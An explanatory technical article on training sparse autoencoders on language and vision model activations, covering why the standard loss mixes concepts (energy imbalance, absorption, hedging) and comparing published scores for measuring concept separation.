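# Training sparse autoencoders to separate concepts

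## What standard training rewards, and why concepts stay mixed

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model or a vision model. It represents each snapshot of that activity as a short list of active units from a very large dictionary. Researchers hope that each unit stands for one concept, meaning a property that a person can name and check in an input, such as a topic, a sentiment or a particular author. They then use the units to detect a concept inside the model, to trace how the model arrives at an output, or to change the output by turning a unit up or down. These uses work only to the extent that different concepts are on different units. The usual training loss measures only how accurately the SAE rebuilds the original activity and how few units it uses, not whether it separates concepts.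 In some known situations, mixing two concepts on one unit improves one of these measures without worsening the other.

### From activation to code and back

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and images into patches. At each layer, it represents each token or patch as a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called an activation. The SAE takes one activation at a time as input. Most SAEs for language models use activations from the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its result.

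Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the basic design in two lines:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Here x is the activation. The encoder subtracts a bias from x, multiplies the result by a matrix with one row for each hidden unit, or latent, and adds a second bias. ReLU then replaces every negative value with zero. This gives the code z, which has one number per latent, nearly all of them zero after training. Each latent also has a decoder direction, a column of W_dec with as many entries as the activation. To compute the reconstruction x̂, the decoder multiplies each active latent's direction by that latent's value, sums the results, and adds the first bias. An SAE has far more latents than the activation has entries. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained SAEs with up to 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations.

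Training minimizes the following loss, averaged over a very large number of activations (40 billion tokens for the GPT-4 SAE just mentioned, which used a variant of it):

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latent values multiplied by a weight λ. It is meant to keep down L0, the average number of active latents per input. Gradient descent can't minimize L0 directly because a count has no useful gradient, so the penalty uses the sum of values instead. This causes two problems. The penalty shrinks every active latent toward zero, including those whose values should be large. The sum can also fall without the code becoming any sparser, if all values get smaller while all decoder directions get longer. Implementations usually prevent this by holding the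 decoder directions at length 1.

Gao and colleagues avoid the penalty with the TopK rule, which keeps the encoder's k largest values for each input and sets the rest to zero. L0 is then k by construction, and only the reconstruction loss remains. BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda introduced in 2024, applies the rule to a whole batch at once, keeping the B × k largest values across B activations. A complicated input can therefore use more latents than a simple one while the average stays at k.

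Wide SAEs tend to leave much of their dictionary unused. Some latents stop firing during training and never recover, because an inactive latent receives no gradient. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not fired for 10 million tokens, and without countermeasures they found up to 90% dead. They started the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added an auxiliary loss that fits the remaining reconstruction error with dead latents. With both measures, 7% of the latents in their largest SAE were dead. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic data with known concepts, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that dead latents become more common in BatchTopK SAEs at an L0 of 15, even with the auxiliary loss. The increase was larger in Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested sub-dictionaries. Many of these latents still fired, but very rarely. An SAE with many dead latents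 is in effect a narrower SAE, and narrowness is one cause of concept mixing.

### Superposition

The dictionary is wider than the activation because networks are thought to represent more concepts than they have dimensions, by giving them directions that overlap. This hypothesis, called superposition, is the proposed explanation for why individual neurons are often polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five concepts in two dimensions, and found that the networks began to share dimensions once the concepts were sparse, meaning absent from most inputs. Overlap causes interference, since reading along one concept's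 direction also picks up part of its neighbours, but concepts that are rarely present together rarely interfere. A nonlinear decoder can remove much of the remaining interference. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), Shi, Li and colleagues show that when two concepts share a single dimension, a ReLU decoder recovers both almost perfectly as they get rarer, while any linear decoder leaves at least half of each one's variance unexplained. SAEs are meant to undo this overlap and produce monosemantic latents, which respond to one concept each. However, the evidence for superposition is weaker than its popularity suggests. Shi and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons also arise when the concept directions are orthogonal but rotated away from the neuron axes, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that dictionary methods can find interpretable latents where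 there is no superposition.

### What the two terms leave out

A good score on the loss is poor evidence that an SAE has separated concepts. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with a limiting case. An infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could assign one latent to every possible activation. It would reconstruct activations perfectly with an L0 of 1, but we would learn nothing about the model from its latents. Real SAEs are far from this limit, but we can't tell from the loss when a better score stops meaning better concepts.

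The loss is also a sum of separate terms, one for each token or patch. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) proves that shuffling an image's patches together with their codes leaves the loss unchanged. That paper is concerned with spatial layout, but the additivity also affects which inputs share latents. Because no term compares the codes of different inputs, the loss does not penalize using entirely different latents for two inputs that share a concept, or the same latent for two unrelated inputs, as long as each input is reconstructed well from few latents. BatchTopK does make inputs in a batch compete with each other, but only on the sizes of their latent values.

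Indifference would leave separation to chance. There are at least three arguments that the loss is worse than indifferent.

### Energy: large concepts first

Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, ran into the problem while trying to make language models forget individual authors. Removing the latents of a standard SAE that fired on an author damaged knowledge about other authors almost as much. Their explanation starts from an idealized activation that is a sum of components, one per concept: x = m₁ + … + m_J. The energy of concept j is the average squared length of its component, E_j = E[‖m_j‖²]. The SAE's reconstruction likewise consists of one estimate m̂_j per concept, and the share of the concept that the SAE captures is

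C_j = 1 − E[‖m_j − m̂_j‖²] / E_j

The total reconstruction error is the sum of the errors on the components. Squaring that sum gives one squared error per concept, plus cross terms between concepts. If the errors on different concepts are uncorrelated, the cross terms average to zero, and

reconstruction loss = Σ_j E_j (1 − C_j)

Increasing the capture of concept j by a small amount ΔC_j therefore lowers the loss by E_j ΔC_j. When a latent could serve either a background concept b or a target concept t, the loss favours the background concept if E_b ΔC_b > E_t ΔC_t. The loss does not account for how much a concept matters to the model's behaviour. For example, a fact about one author may determine the model's answer to a question but account for very little of the activation's variance.

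Zehavi and colleagues measured how lopsided the energies are in a Qwen model trained on text about fictitious authors from TOFU, an unlearning benchmark. They took activations from the fourth layer before the output. As background they used text about the authors to be kept, together with Wiki text. Using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, they measured a variance of 3,787,695 along the background's top three directions. They then removed these directions from the target authors' activations and repeated the analysis on what was left, where the top three directions had a variance of 11,517. The background's variance is about 329 times as large, so an SAE that captures another 0.3% of it lowers its loss by as much as one that goes from capturing none of the target's three directions to capturing all of them.

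The ratio of 329 should not be generalized far beyond this setting. Zehavi and colleagues acknowledge that what remains after removing three directions is still a mixture of author-specific and general variation, though they report that a random split of the same data gives a far smaller gap. They also train their SAEs on standardized activations, in which every dimension has a variance of 1. This model's activations have 1,536 dimensions, so their total variance after standardization is about 1,536, and the figure of 3.8 million can only come from the raw activations. If a few dimensions with very large values account for most of that figure, the imbalance during SAE training was much smaller than 329. However, the 11,517 is an average over target tokens only. The target's energy would be lower still over a whole training set in which the target is rare, which would increase the imbalance.

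Zehavi and colleagues say explicitly that their argument describes an incentive and is not an impossibility result, which seems right. The gain from the background is E_b ΔC_b, and ΔC_b shrinks as the SAE captures more of the background. A wide SAE with a high L0 eventually has little left to gain there, so a new latent helps most by representing the target. The formula also assumes uncorrelated errors, which is an idealization because real concept directions overlap. It does support the prediction that an SAE learns small concepts late and, under a tight budget, may represent them only as a minor part of latents that mainly represent something else. Zehavi and colleagues add a contrastive loss to their SAE for this reason.

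### Absorption and splitting

The sparsity term can worsen separation even when the SAE has room for every concept. Suppose a specific concept never occurs without a general one, just as the word "short" never occurs without "starts with S". If the general concept has direction g and the specific one has direction s, where g and s are orthogonal and have length 1, the possible activations are g and g + s.

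The separated solution gives each concept its own latent. On g + s both latents take the value 1, so two latents are active and the L1 sum is 2. The merged solution changes the decoder direction of the specific latent to (g + s)/√2, which also has length 1. This latent then reconstructs g + s on its own with the value √2 ≈ 1.41, so only one latent is active and the L1 sum drops to 1.41. The general latent must stay at zero on g + s, which a one-layer encoder can achieve. With encoder weights g − s, the general latent's value is 1 on g and 0 on g + s. Both solutions reconstruct every input exactly, so the merged one has the lower loss for any λ above zero. TopK has no L1 sum to reduce, but merging frees one of the k active latents to represent another concept in the same activation.

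Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this failure absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire where a more specific latent has taken over its direction. They first produced it in a toy setting with four orthogonal concepts in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four latents. One concept was present in 25% of the inputs and the other three in 5% each. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one of the rarer concepts occur only together with the frequent one, still in 5% of inputs. The SAE converged to the merged solution for this pair. The general latent did not fire when the rarer concept was present, and the specific latent pointed at the sum of both concepts. The SAE still recovered the two independent concepts cleanly.

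Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. In one SAE at layer 3, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looks like a detector for tokens that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.81. It fires on the other S-words in a test prompt but not on "short", where latent 1085, which detects variants of that word, fires instead. They compared both latents with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations to detect "starts with S". The decoder direction of 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of 6510's. But 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short", so it adds roughly the same amount of the S direction. Setting 1085 to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for S over other letters. When they removed the probe's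 direction from 1085 before setting the latent to zero, the effect was no longer significant. Together, the two interventions are good evidence that the S information had moved into the word's latent.

Beyond this single token, the wider survey found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs tested, whatever their width or L0. First-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall at low L0, and the reverse at high L0. No SAE matched the linear probe. First letters are unusually convenient to test because every token's label is beyond dispute. It is harder to establish how often absorption affects topics or sentiments, though any concept with frequent special cases meets the condition in the arithmetic above.

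Research on absorption grew out of research on splitting, a milder phenomenon. As SAEs get wider, one latent of a smaller SAE often becomes several in a larger one, such as when "math" splits into "algebra", "geometry" and so on. In a layer-0 SAE from Gemma Scope, one latent fires on tokens that start with a lowercase l and another on tokens that start with an uppercase L. A user who finds both can treat them as one concept, and for some purposes the finer division is more useful. Absorption can't be repaired this way, because the exceptions are arbitrary and the general latent appears to work on the examples people usually inspect.

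### Hedging

When the SAE has too few latents to give each concept its own, the mixing has a different cause. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested the simplest case, with two orthogonal concepts and an SAE with one latent. The general concept g was present in 25% of inputs, and the specific concept s appeared only with g, in a fifth of those inputs. The ideal latent would represent only g, but the trained latent also contained s, at about a quarter of the weight of g, in both its encoder and its decoder. In what they call hedging, the SAE mixes components of correlated concepts into one latent because reconstructing both imperfectly gives a lower squared error than reconstructing one perfectly.

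A short calculation reproduces their number. Let the latent have the direction cos θ · g + sin θ · s in both encoder and decoder, without biases. On g alone, which makes up 20% of inputs, the squared error is sin²θ. On g + s, which makes up 5%, it is 1 − sin 2θ. The expected loss is therefore

0.2 sin²θ + 0.05 (1 − sin 2θ)

A pure latent has θ = 0 and a loss of 0.050. The loss is lowest, at 0.038, when tan 2θ = 0.5, which gives an angle of about 13 degrees. At that angle, the weight of s is tan θ ≈ 0.24 times the weight of g, close to the quarter in the experiment. A stronger L1 penalty did not help, because s occurs only where the latent is already firing, so mixing it in doesn't make the latent fire more often.

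Hedging can occur without a strict hierarchy. When s occurred in 20% of the inputs with g and in 10% of those without it, the latent mixed the two concepts at an L1 weight of 0.001 but not at 0.1. When the concepts were anti-correlated, the latent contained a negative amount of s, and no penalty removed it. An SAE with as many latents as concepts recovered both despite the correlation. In these toy settings, width is therefore the deciding factor for merely correlated concepts, but a strict hierarchy still causes absorption in a wide SAE.

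Nobody knows how many concepts a language model has, so the test has to be indirect. Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained SAEs, continued training for 250 million tokens, and measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, compared with a copy trained for longer without the new latents. If an old latent had been carrying part of a concept because the SAE had too few latents, it should lose that part once the concept has its own latent. On Gemma-2-2B, with widths from 128 to 65,536, this movement was much larger at 4,096 latents and below, and it did not reach zero at any width. To control for noise, they subtracted the movement along random directions. This may subtract too little, because real latents and training noise both concentrate where activations vary most, and random directions do not. Some of the remaining movement may therefore be noise, although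 it is harder for noise to explain why the movement depends so steeply on width.

Widening an SAE reduces hedging but increases absorption, and narrowing it does the reverse, so choosing a width means trading one problem for the other. Matryoshka training has a similar tradeoff, with less absorption but more hedging in its narrow inner levels.

### The claimed tradeoff between rate, distortion and polysemanticity

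*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) argues that absorption and hedging belong to one general conflict. It borrows two terms from information theory, calling an SAE's L0 its rate R and its reconstruction loss its distortion D, and adds a polysemanticity P. Assuming the true concept directions are known, P is the average over all latents of 1 minus the squared cosine between the latent's direction and the best-matching concept direction. A latent that points exactly at one concept contributes 0, while an equal mixture of two orthogonal concepts, like the merged latent (g + s)/√2 above, contributes 1/2. The paper studies R*(D₀, P₀), the smallest rate that any SAE can reach while keeping distortion at or below D₀ and polysemanticity at or below P₀.

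In their most general theorem, Mencattini and colleagues prove that R* never falls when the limit on polysemanticity becomes stricter, and that distortion at a fixed rate never falls either. The theorem requires no assumptions about the concepts, but it is a modest result. Every SAE that meets a strict limit also meets a looser one, so loosening the limit can only add candidates, and the same proof would work for any other property in place of polysemanticity. A stricter limit may leave R* and distortion unchanged, as they acknowledge, so their remark that more monosemanticity is "never a free lunch" does not follow from this theorem alone.

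The stronger result assumes a simplified setting in which concepts are orthogonal and each is either present at full strength or absent. The SAE has no biases, and a latent contains each concept either completely or not at all. In a monosemantic SAE, each concept in an input either activates its latent, which adds 1 to the rate, or is missed, which adds 1 to the distortion. So D + R equals the average number of concepts present. A latent that merges two concepts breaks this equality, because it adds 1 to the rate but removes 2 from the distortion when both are present. From this Mencattini and colleagues derive a "rate tax". If the best unrestricted SAE with a rate of at most k has distortion D∞, then any monosemantic SAE that reconstructs at least as well must have a rate above k. But the theorem takes as a premise that no monosemantic SAE with a rate of at most k reaches D∞. It therefore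 assumes that the tax exists and adds a lower bound on its size.

Whether the premise holds depends on which concepts occur together, and here the paper has its most informative example. Take three concepts a, b and c, an SAE with two latents, and k = 2. Suppose the best monosemantic SAE represents b and c and drops a. Replacing the latent for b with a joint latent for a + b lowers the loss exactly when

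p_ab + p_abc > p_b + p_bc

where p_ab is the probability that a and b are present and c is not, and so on. The left side is how often b comes with a, and the right side is how often b comes without a. The joint latent therefore wins when a is present in more than half of the inputs that contain b.

Mencattini and colleagues conclude that polysemanticity is driven by co-occurrence and that correlation, the cause proposed in the work on hedging, is at best a proxy. They are strictly right, because three independent concepts that are each present in 60% of inputs satisfy the inequality with zero correlation. But the distinction matters much less for the sparse concepts that SAEs are meant to find. An independent concept that is present in 1% of inputs is also present in 1% of the inputs with b, and only a strong dependence could raise that share above half. The threshold of one half also depends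 on the assumption that a latent includes each concept wholly or not at all. In the merely correlated case from the hedging experiments, g was present in 40% of the inputs that contained s. Under that assumption, a pure latent would be better, with an expected error of 0.125 against 0.275 for the joint latent. But the trained latent could include a fraction of s, and at a low penalty it did. Real SAEs can do the same, so they can mix concepts whose co-occurrence is well below one half.

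Some evidence for the tradeoff comes from outside the simplified world. Mencattini and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on synthetic data with 20 concepts in 6 dimensions, varying k from 1 to 8 and the weight of a penalty on polysemanticity, over seven random seeds. Lower polysemanticity came with a higher rate or higher distortion. Twenty directions cannot all be orthogonal in six dimensions, so the tradeoff appeared even without the most restrictive assumption, that concept directions are orthogonal. In a real model's activations, the concept directions are unknown, so P cannot be computed and the tradeoff remains a conjecture.

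They conclude that reducing polysemanticity without raising rate or distortion requires changing the training data, and that changing the architecture or optimizer will not work. This understates the role of width, since even in their own example a third latent would make it unnecessary to drop a concept. The conclusion also covers only improvements that raise neither rate nor distortion. A third term in the training loss can trade a somewhat higher L0 or somewhat worse reconstruction for cleaner latents, which is how their own penalty lowered polysemanticity in the synthetic runs.

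## Defining concept separation and choosing a score

Anyone who adds a third term to the loss must define "cleaner latents" and decide how to measure them. Nobody can compute the rate-distortion work's polysemanticity P for a real model, so researchers have proposed scores that rely on labelled inputs, on a second model, or on the codes alone. These scores often disagree, partly because "separation" can mean at least four properties.

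### Four meanings of separation

Suppose someone wants an SAE to isolate the concept "sports" in news texts. The concept is separable if some boundary in the model's activation space has the sports texts on one side and all other texts on the other. Separability depends only on the model's activations, not on the SAE, and the usual test is a linear probe, which looks for a flat boundary. Detection means one latent fires on all or nearly all sports texts. Selectivity means this latent stays at zero on texts about anything else, and most people use "monosemantic" to mean selectivity. A latent has distinct values if its values on sports texts differ clearly from its values on other texts, even though it may fire on both.

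An SAE can pass one of these tests and fail another:

| Behaviour of the "sports" latent | Separable | Detected | Selective | Distinct values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires at about 10 on all sports texts and at about 3 on all business texts | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Fires at about 10 on all sports and all business texts, though a probe tells them apart | yes | yes | no | no |
| Fires on a tenth of the sports texts and on nothing else, though a probe finds them all | yes | no | yes | no |
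| Fires at similar values on every text, because the sports texts lie in the middle of the others | no | yes | no | no |

The latent in the first row looks polysemantic if you only check whether it fires, but with a threshold of 6 it is a perfect sports detector. The latent in the third row is an extreme example of how absorption affects a general latent.

Separability is easy to overstate. In a space with 1,536 dimensions, a flat boundary can reproduce any labelling of up to 1,537 points in general position, even a random one. A probe is evidence of separability only if it also works on texts it did not see in training.

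Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, define related notions using sets. They treat a concept as the set C of inputs that have it, and a latent as the set θ of inputs on which it fires. The latent detects the concept if θ covers C. It separates the concept if θ and C are the same set, which combines detection with selectivity. The separation error is the share of inputs that belong to only one of the two sets. Their strictest notion, approximation, also counts regions of activation space that contain no data, because a latent can have zero separation error on a dataset and still fire on a large empty region.

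### When one latent is enough

The shape of the region where a latent can fire limits which concepts it can isolate. A ReLU latent has the value max(0, w·x + b), so it fires on one side of a flat boundary. A JumpReLU latent, which stays at zero until its input passes a learned threshold, also has a flat boundary. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues conclude in *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) that both designs implicitly assume concepts are linearly separable.

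A TopK latent's input also has to rank among the k highest, so the region where it fires depends on all the other latents. If the biases are zero, doubling an activation's length doubles every latent's input and leaves the ranking unchanged, so which latents fire depends only on the activation's direction. TopK therefore suits concepts that differ in direction, including some that no flat boundary can isolate, but the same latents fire for weak and strong instances along the same direction.

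TopK's second limitation is that it uses the same number of latents for every input. Hindupur and colleagues point out that concepts differ in how many dimensions they occupy. For example, truth may need a single direction, while the days of the week form a circle in a plane. Unlike TopK SAEs, ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs can use more latents for one concept than for another. BatchTopK relaxes TopK's constraint.

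These arguments concern single latents, but several ReLU latents together can isolate a concept that none of them isolates alone. Zhang and colleagues analyse combinations in which the concept counts as present only when all the chosen latents fire. Their conditions use the convex hull of a set of points, the smallest region that contains the points and every straight line between two of its own points. Let D be the set of inputs without the concept. For a finite dataset, the conditions reduce to the following:

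- One latent can separate C from D exactly when hull(C) and hull(D) do not overlap.
- Some finite combination of latents can separate them exactly when hull(C) contains no point of D.

In a two-dimensional example, one concept forms a small cluster and another forms a ring around it. No single latent can isolate the cluster, because the ring's convex hull contains it. Three latents can isolate it if all three must fire, because their flat boundaries can form a triangle around it. Requiring all the latents to fire cannot isolate the ring, however wide the SAE is, because any region defined this way that contains the ring also contains the cluster. But the same triangle isolates the ring if the three boundaries face outwards and the ring counts as present when any one of the latents fires. Split latents can be combined in the same way.

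The theorems prove that suitable latents exist but don't guarantee that training will find them, and the experiments show that trained latents can be much worse. Zhang and colleagues first trained SAEs on synthetic clusters in two dimensions and reported the best of ten random seeds. For a concept surrounded by others, the best single ReLU latent reached an F1 of 0.405 and a combination of seven reached 0.887, as expected from the geometry. But a concept at the edge of the data, which one flat boundary can isolate, also reached an F1 of only 0.475 with one ReLU latent, compared with 0.996 with three. A simple concept may therefore need several latents because the dictionary is badly aligned with it.

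They then embedded images from ten ImageNet classes (the Imagenette dataset) with the vision model DINOv3, and sentences from Yelp reviews with an OpenAI text model. For each class, they ranked the latents by F1 and combined the best 1 to 20. In one ReLU SAE, the best single latent for tench, a fish, had an F1 of 0.446, and five latents together had 0.768. Tench was among the classes that a linear classifier separated most easily, so the concept is clearly separable even though no single latent isolates it. For one-star Yelp sentences, combining three latents raised F1 only from 0.541 to 0.590. The labels may partly explain why F1 stayed low, since each sentence inherits the rating of its whole review, and a one-star review can contain neutral or even friendly sentences.

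Among ReLU SAEs, several latents together gave the best score for 13 of the 15 classes. Across both ReLU and TopK SAEs, a single TopK latent gave the best score for 12 of the 15. This is probably because competition with other latents adds boundaries to a TopK latent's region, so one latent can separate a class that would otherwise need several. Denser SAEs needed larger combinations, with a rank correlation of 0.76 to 0.82 between L0 and the best number of latents. Zhang and colleagues counted any value above zero as firing, so a latent with distinct values, like the one in the first row of the table, would score poorly even though a higher threshold would fix this.

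### The Jensen-Shannon score

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measure distinct values directly. They call the result a concept separability score, although it is a property of individual latents and not of the activation space. It requires inputs with labels for k concepts. For each latent, one collects its values on the inputs of concept i and estimates their distribution p_i, for example with a histogram. The score then compares these distributions with their average m:

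m = (p₁ + … + p_k) / k

JSD = H(m) − (1/k) Σ_i H(p_i)

D = √(JSD / log₂ k)

H is the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which measures in bits how spread out a distribution is. If the latent behaves the same way for every concept, each p_i equals m and the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero. If no two concepts share any values, the JSD reaches its maximum of log₂ k. D rescales the JSD to a distance between 0 and 1, and a layer's score is the average of D over all its units.

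A latent might fire on every input, with either a low or a high positive value. For the first concept, 80% of the values are low and 20% are high, and for the second concept the shares are reversed. The average of the two distributions, (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each concept's own distribution has an entropy of 0.72 bits. The divergence is therefore 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits, and because log₂ 2 is 1, the distance is √0.28 ≈ 0.53. Measuring only whether the latent fires would show no difference between the concepts.

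If both concepts are equally common, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about which one is present, and seeing the latent's value removes 0.28 bits of it on average. Taking the square root makes this result look more impressive, because a latent that lets us guess the concept correctly 80% of the time then scores more than half of the maximum, although it provides little more than a quarter of the information.

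Fereidouni and colleagues compared the neurons of Gemma-2-2B, meaning the individual entries of its activations, with the latents of four Gemma Scope SAEs. Their labels were parts of speech, news topics (AG News), emotions, encyclopedia categories (DBpedia) and types of named entity:

| Units | L0 | Parts of speech | AG News | Emotions | DBpedia | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma neurons | – | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 |
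| SAE, 16k latents | 116 | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
| SAE, 16k latents | 285 | 0.425 | 0.567 | 0.389 | 0.543 | 0.511 |
| SAE, 65k latents | 93 | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |
| SAE, 65k latents | 197 | 0.549 | 0.626 | 0.407 | 0.644 | 0.537 |

Every SAE scored higher than the neurons on every dataset, and an SAE for a version of DeepSeek-R1 showed the same pattern. The gain was smallest for emotions in Gemma. A cruder measure of overlap agrees with the ranking. It takes the 80 units with the highest average values for each concept and computes the fraction of all selected units that every concept has in common. For parts of speech, the overlap was about 38% among the neurons and 18% among the latents of the 16k SAE with an L0 of 116.

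### Does the score reward sparsity?

As an exception to the formula, a unit that is active for only one concept scores 1. Some such rule seems necessary, because the formula gives its maximum to a latent with different values for every concept, which is close to the opposite of a monosemantic latent. A latent that fires on every DBpedia text of one category and on none from the other 13 detects that category perfectly. But if zeros count as values, it has only two outcomes, and the formula gives it a distance of only 0.31. With four categories, the same detector would score 0.64.

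Leaving out the zeros would avoid this problem but create another, because the score would not depend on how often a latent fires. A latent that fires on 90% of sports texts and 1% of business texts, with the same range of values, would score 0. The formula, read literally, includes zeros, but the rule makes more sense without them, since a concept can have no values only if zeros are excluded. Anyone who implements the score has to decide whether to include zeros and how to score a latent that never fires on the labelled data.

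The rule has the side effect of favouring sparse codes. Suppose a latent is unrelated to any of k equally common concepts and fires at random m times in the labelled data. The probability that all m firings belong to the same concept is k^(1−m). With four concepts, this is 1 if the latent fires once, 1/4 if it fires twice and 1/16 if it fires three times. A latent that fires only once therefore always scores 1, even if it is unrelated to the concepts. Histograms with narrow bins have a similar bias even without the rule, because a few random values will often fall into different bins for different concepts.

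The base model's neurons never benefit from this, because they are active on almost every input. The effect could be large. If 30% of an SAE's latents scored 1 through the rule and the rest scored 0.343, the same as Gemma's neurons, the average would be 0.54, almost exactly the 16k SAE's score for parts of speech. The real share may be much lower, but the published averages do not rule out 30%.

At each width, the SAE with the lower L0 scored higher on all five datasets. Fereidouni and colleagues conclude that sparsity makes concepts more distinct, which may be true, but rarer firing would produce the same pattern through the rule alone. The score is better supported by its correlation with how precisely partial suppression removes a concept (r = 0.77), although this figure pools SAEs with base models and may largely reflect the difference between the two groups.

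The rule therefore rewards sparsity itself, and two precautions would show by how much. One is to exclude latents that fire too rarely on the labelled data. Fereidouni and colleagues do this in their concept-removal experiments, where a latent has to fire on at least 10% of a concept's inputs. The other is to shuffle the concept labels, recompute the score and report the difference. Shuffling destroys any real relation between values and concepts but leaves the number of firings unchanged, so any remaining score is due to chance and the rule.

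### The Feature Monosemanticity Score

A high average over all latents is of little use to someone who needs one particular concept. *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) instead introduces a score for individual concepts, the Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS). It requires inputs with and without the concept, and measures how completely one latent accounts for the difference.

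The procedure trains a decision tree, a classifier that asks a series of questions of the form "is latent j above this threshold?". The latent in the tree's opening question is the most informative one, and a₀ is the accuracy it reaches alone. The procedure then removes this latent, trains a new tree and records the accuracy a₁ of the best remaining latent. After p removals the accuracy is a_p. Since guessing gives 0.5 on balanced data, the local score

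FMS_local@p = 2 (a₀ − a_p)

is 1 if the best latent is perfect and nothing is left after the removal, and 0 if another latent is just as good. The global score measures how much accuracy the other latents add. Let c_i be the accuracy of the original tree with i latents, and n the number it needs to come close to perfect accuracy. Then

FMS_global = 1 − (1/n) Σ_i (c_i − a₀)

The full score for one concept is

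FMS@p = a₀ × (FMS_local@p + FMS_global) / 2

and with several concepts one takes the average. In an example with a public SAE for Llama 3, the best latent had an accuracy of 0.75. Removing it barely mattered, which gave a local score of 0.10, and the global score was 0.79. The result is 0.75 × 0.89 / 2 ≈ 0.33, or 0.34 in the published figure, presumably because of rounding.

It is better to report all three parts of the score along with the total, because the total is hard to interpret alone. If a code contains no information about the concept, its best latent has an accuracy a₀ of 0.5. Removing that latent changes nothing, so the local score is 0, and adding others does not help, so the global score is 1. The total is then 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.25. In the experiments of Härle and colleagues, ordinary SAEs had an average FMS@1 of 0.27, against 0.52 for SAEs trained with concept labels. The best latents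 of the ordinary SAEs had an average accuracy of 0.70, so these SAEs did contain information about the concepts. They scored close to 0.25 because many other latents carried the same concepts. Their a₀ distinguishes them from a code with no information, which the total cannot do.

The 0.27 figure is also a poor guide to ordinary SAEs, because Härle and colleagues kept 2,048 of 24,576 latents active on each token, about twenty times the L0 of the sparser Gemma SAEs above. With that many latents active, a concept can be spread across many more of them.

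FMS tests one concept at a time against its absence, so it measures selectivity only against concepts that appear in the negative examples. Two of the concepts in the experiments were toxicity and Shakespearean style. A latent that fired on both could score well on each if the non-toxic texts contained no Shakespeare and the modern texts contained nothing toxic. The local score, by contrast, can underrate a selective latent when concepts are related. If postcodes usually appear next to street names, a good latent for street names also predicts postcodes, which lowers a postcode latent's score even if that latent is perfectly selective.

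Both label-based scores also depend on the list of concepts. Zhang and colleagues examined 36 SAEs of Gemma-2-2B on the first-letter task. For each letter, they took the most specific latent that fired on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. The tokens the latent fired on roughly matched the letter in only 5% of cases. For example, the latent for b also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". This latent is impure when measured against first letters, but it may consistently represent something like "this letter near the start of a word", which nobody had labeled.

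### Scores that need no concept labels

For images, one can ask instead whether the inputs that activate a latent resemble each other. The MonoSemanticity score (MS) of Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, requires a large and varied set of images and a separate image encoder, a network that turns each image into a vector. Let s_nm be the cosine similarity of the vectors for images n and m. For each latent, let ã_n be its value on image n, rescaled so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. Each pair of images has the weight ã_n ã_m, and the score is the weighted average similarity over all pairs of different images:

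MS = Σ ã_n ã_m s_nm / Σ ã_n ã_m

The printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the sum of the weights. This must be a slip, because the published scores go up to 1.00, and the printed version would give only 0.00008 for a latent that fired at full strength on 10 of 1,000 images with a similarity of 0.9 to one another. An implementation should use the weighted average described in the text.

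MS has the best human validation of the four scores. Pach and colleagues showed people the 16 most activating images for each of two units and asked which set was more focused on one thing. In 1,000 comparisons, the majority of three annotators agreed with MS 79.0% of the time. Agreement was 93.5% when the two units' scores differed by 0.8 to 0.9, but only 55.7% when they differed by less than 0.1. Small differences in MS are therefore almost meaningless for a single pair of latents.

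They applied the score to SAEs for CLIP, a model that relates images to text, with DINOv2 as the separate encoder. The best original neuron scored 0.01, and the best latent in an SAE of the same width scored between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the layer and the type of SAE. With 64 times as many latents, the best score was 1.00 for every layer and type. The best score is a generous basis for comparing SAEs, because a wider SAE has more chances to produce a high score, and a latent that fires only on two nearly identical photographs scores close to 1. Across all latents, scores rose as SAEs widened to four times the original width and fell beyond that.

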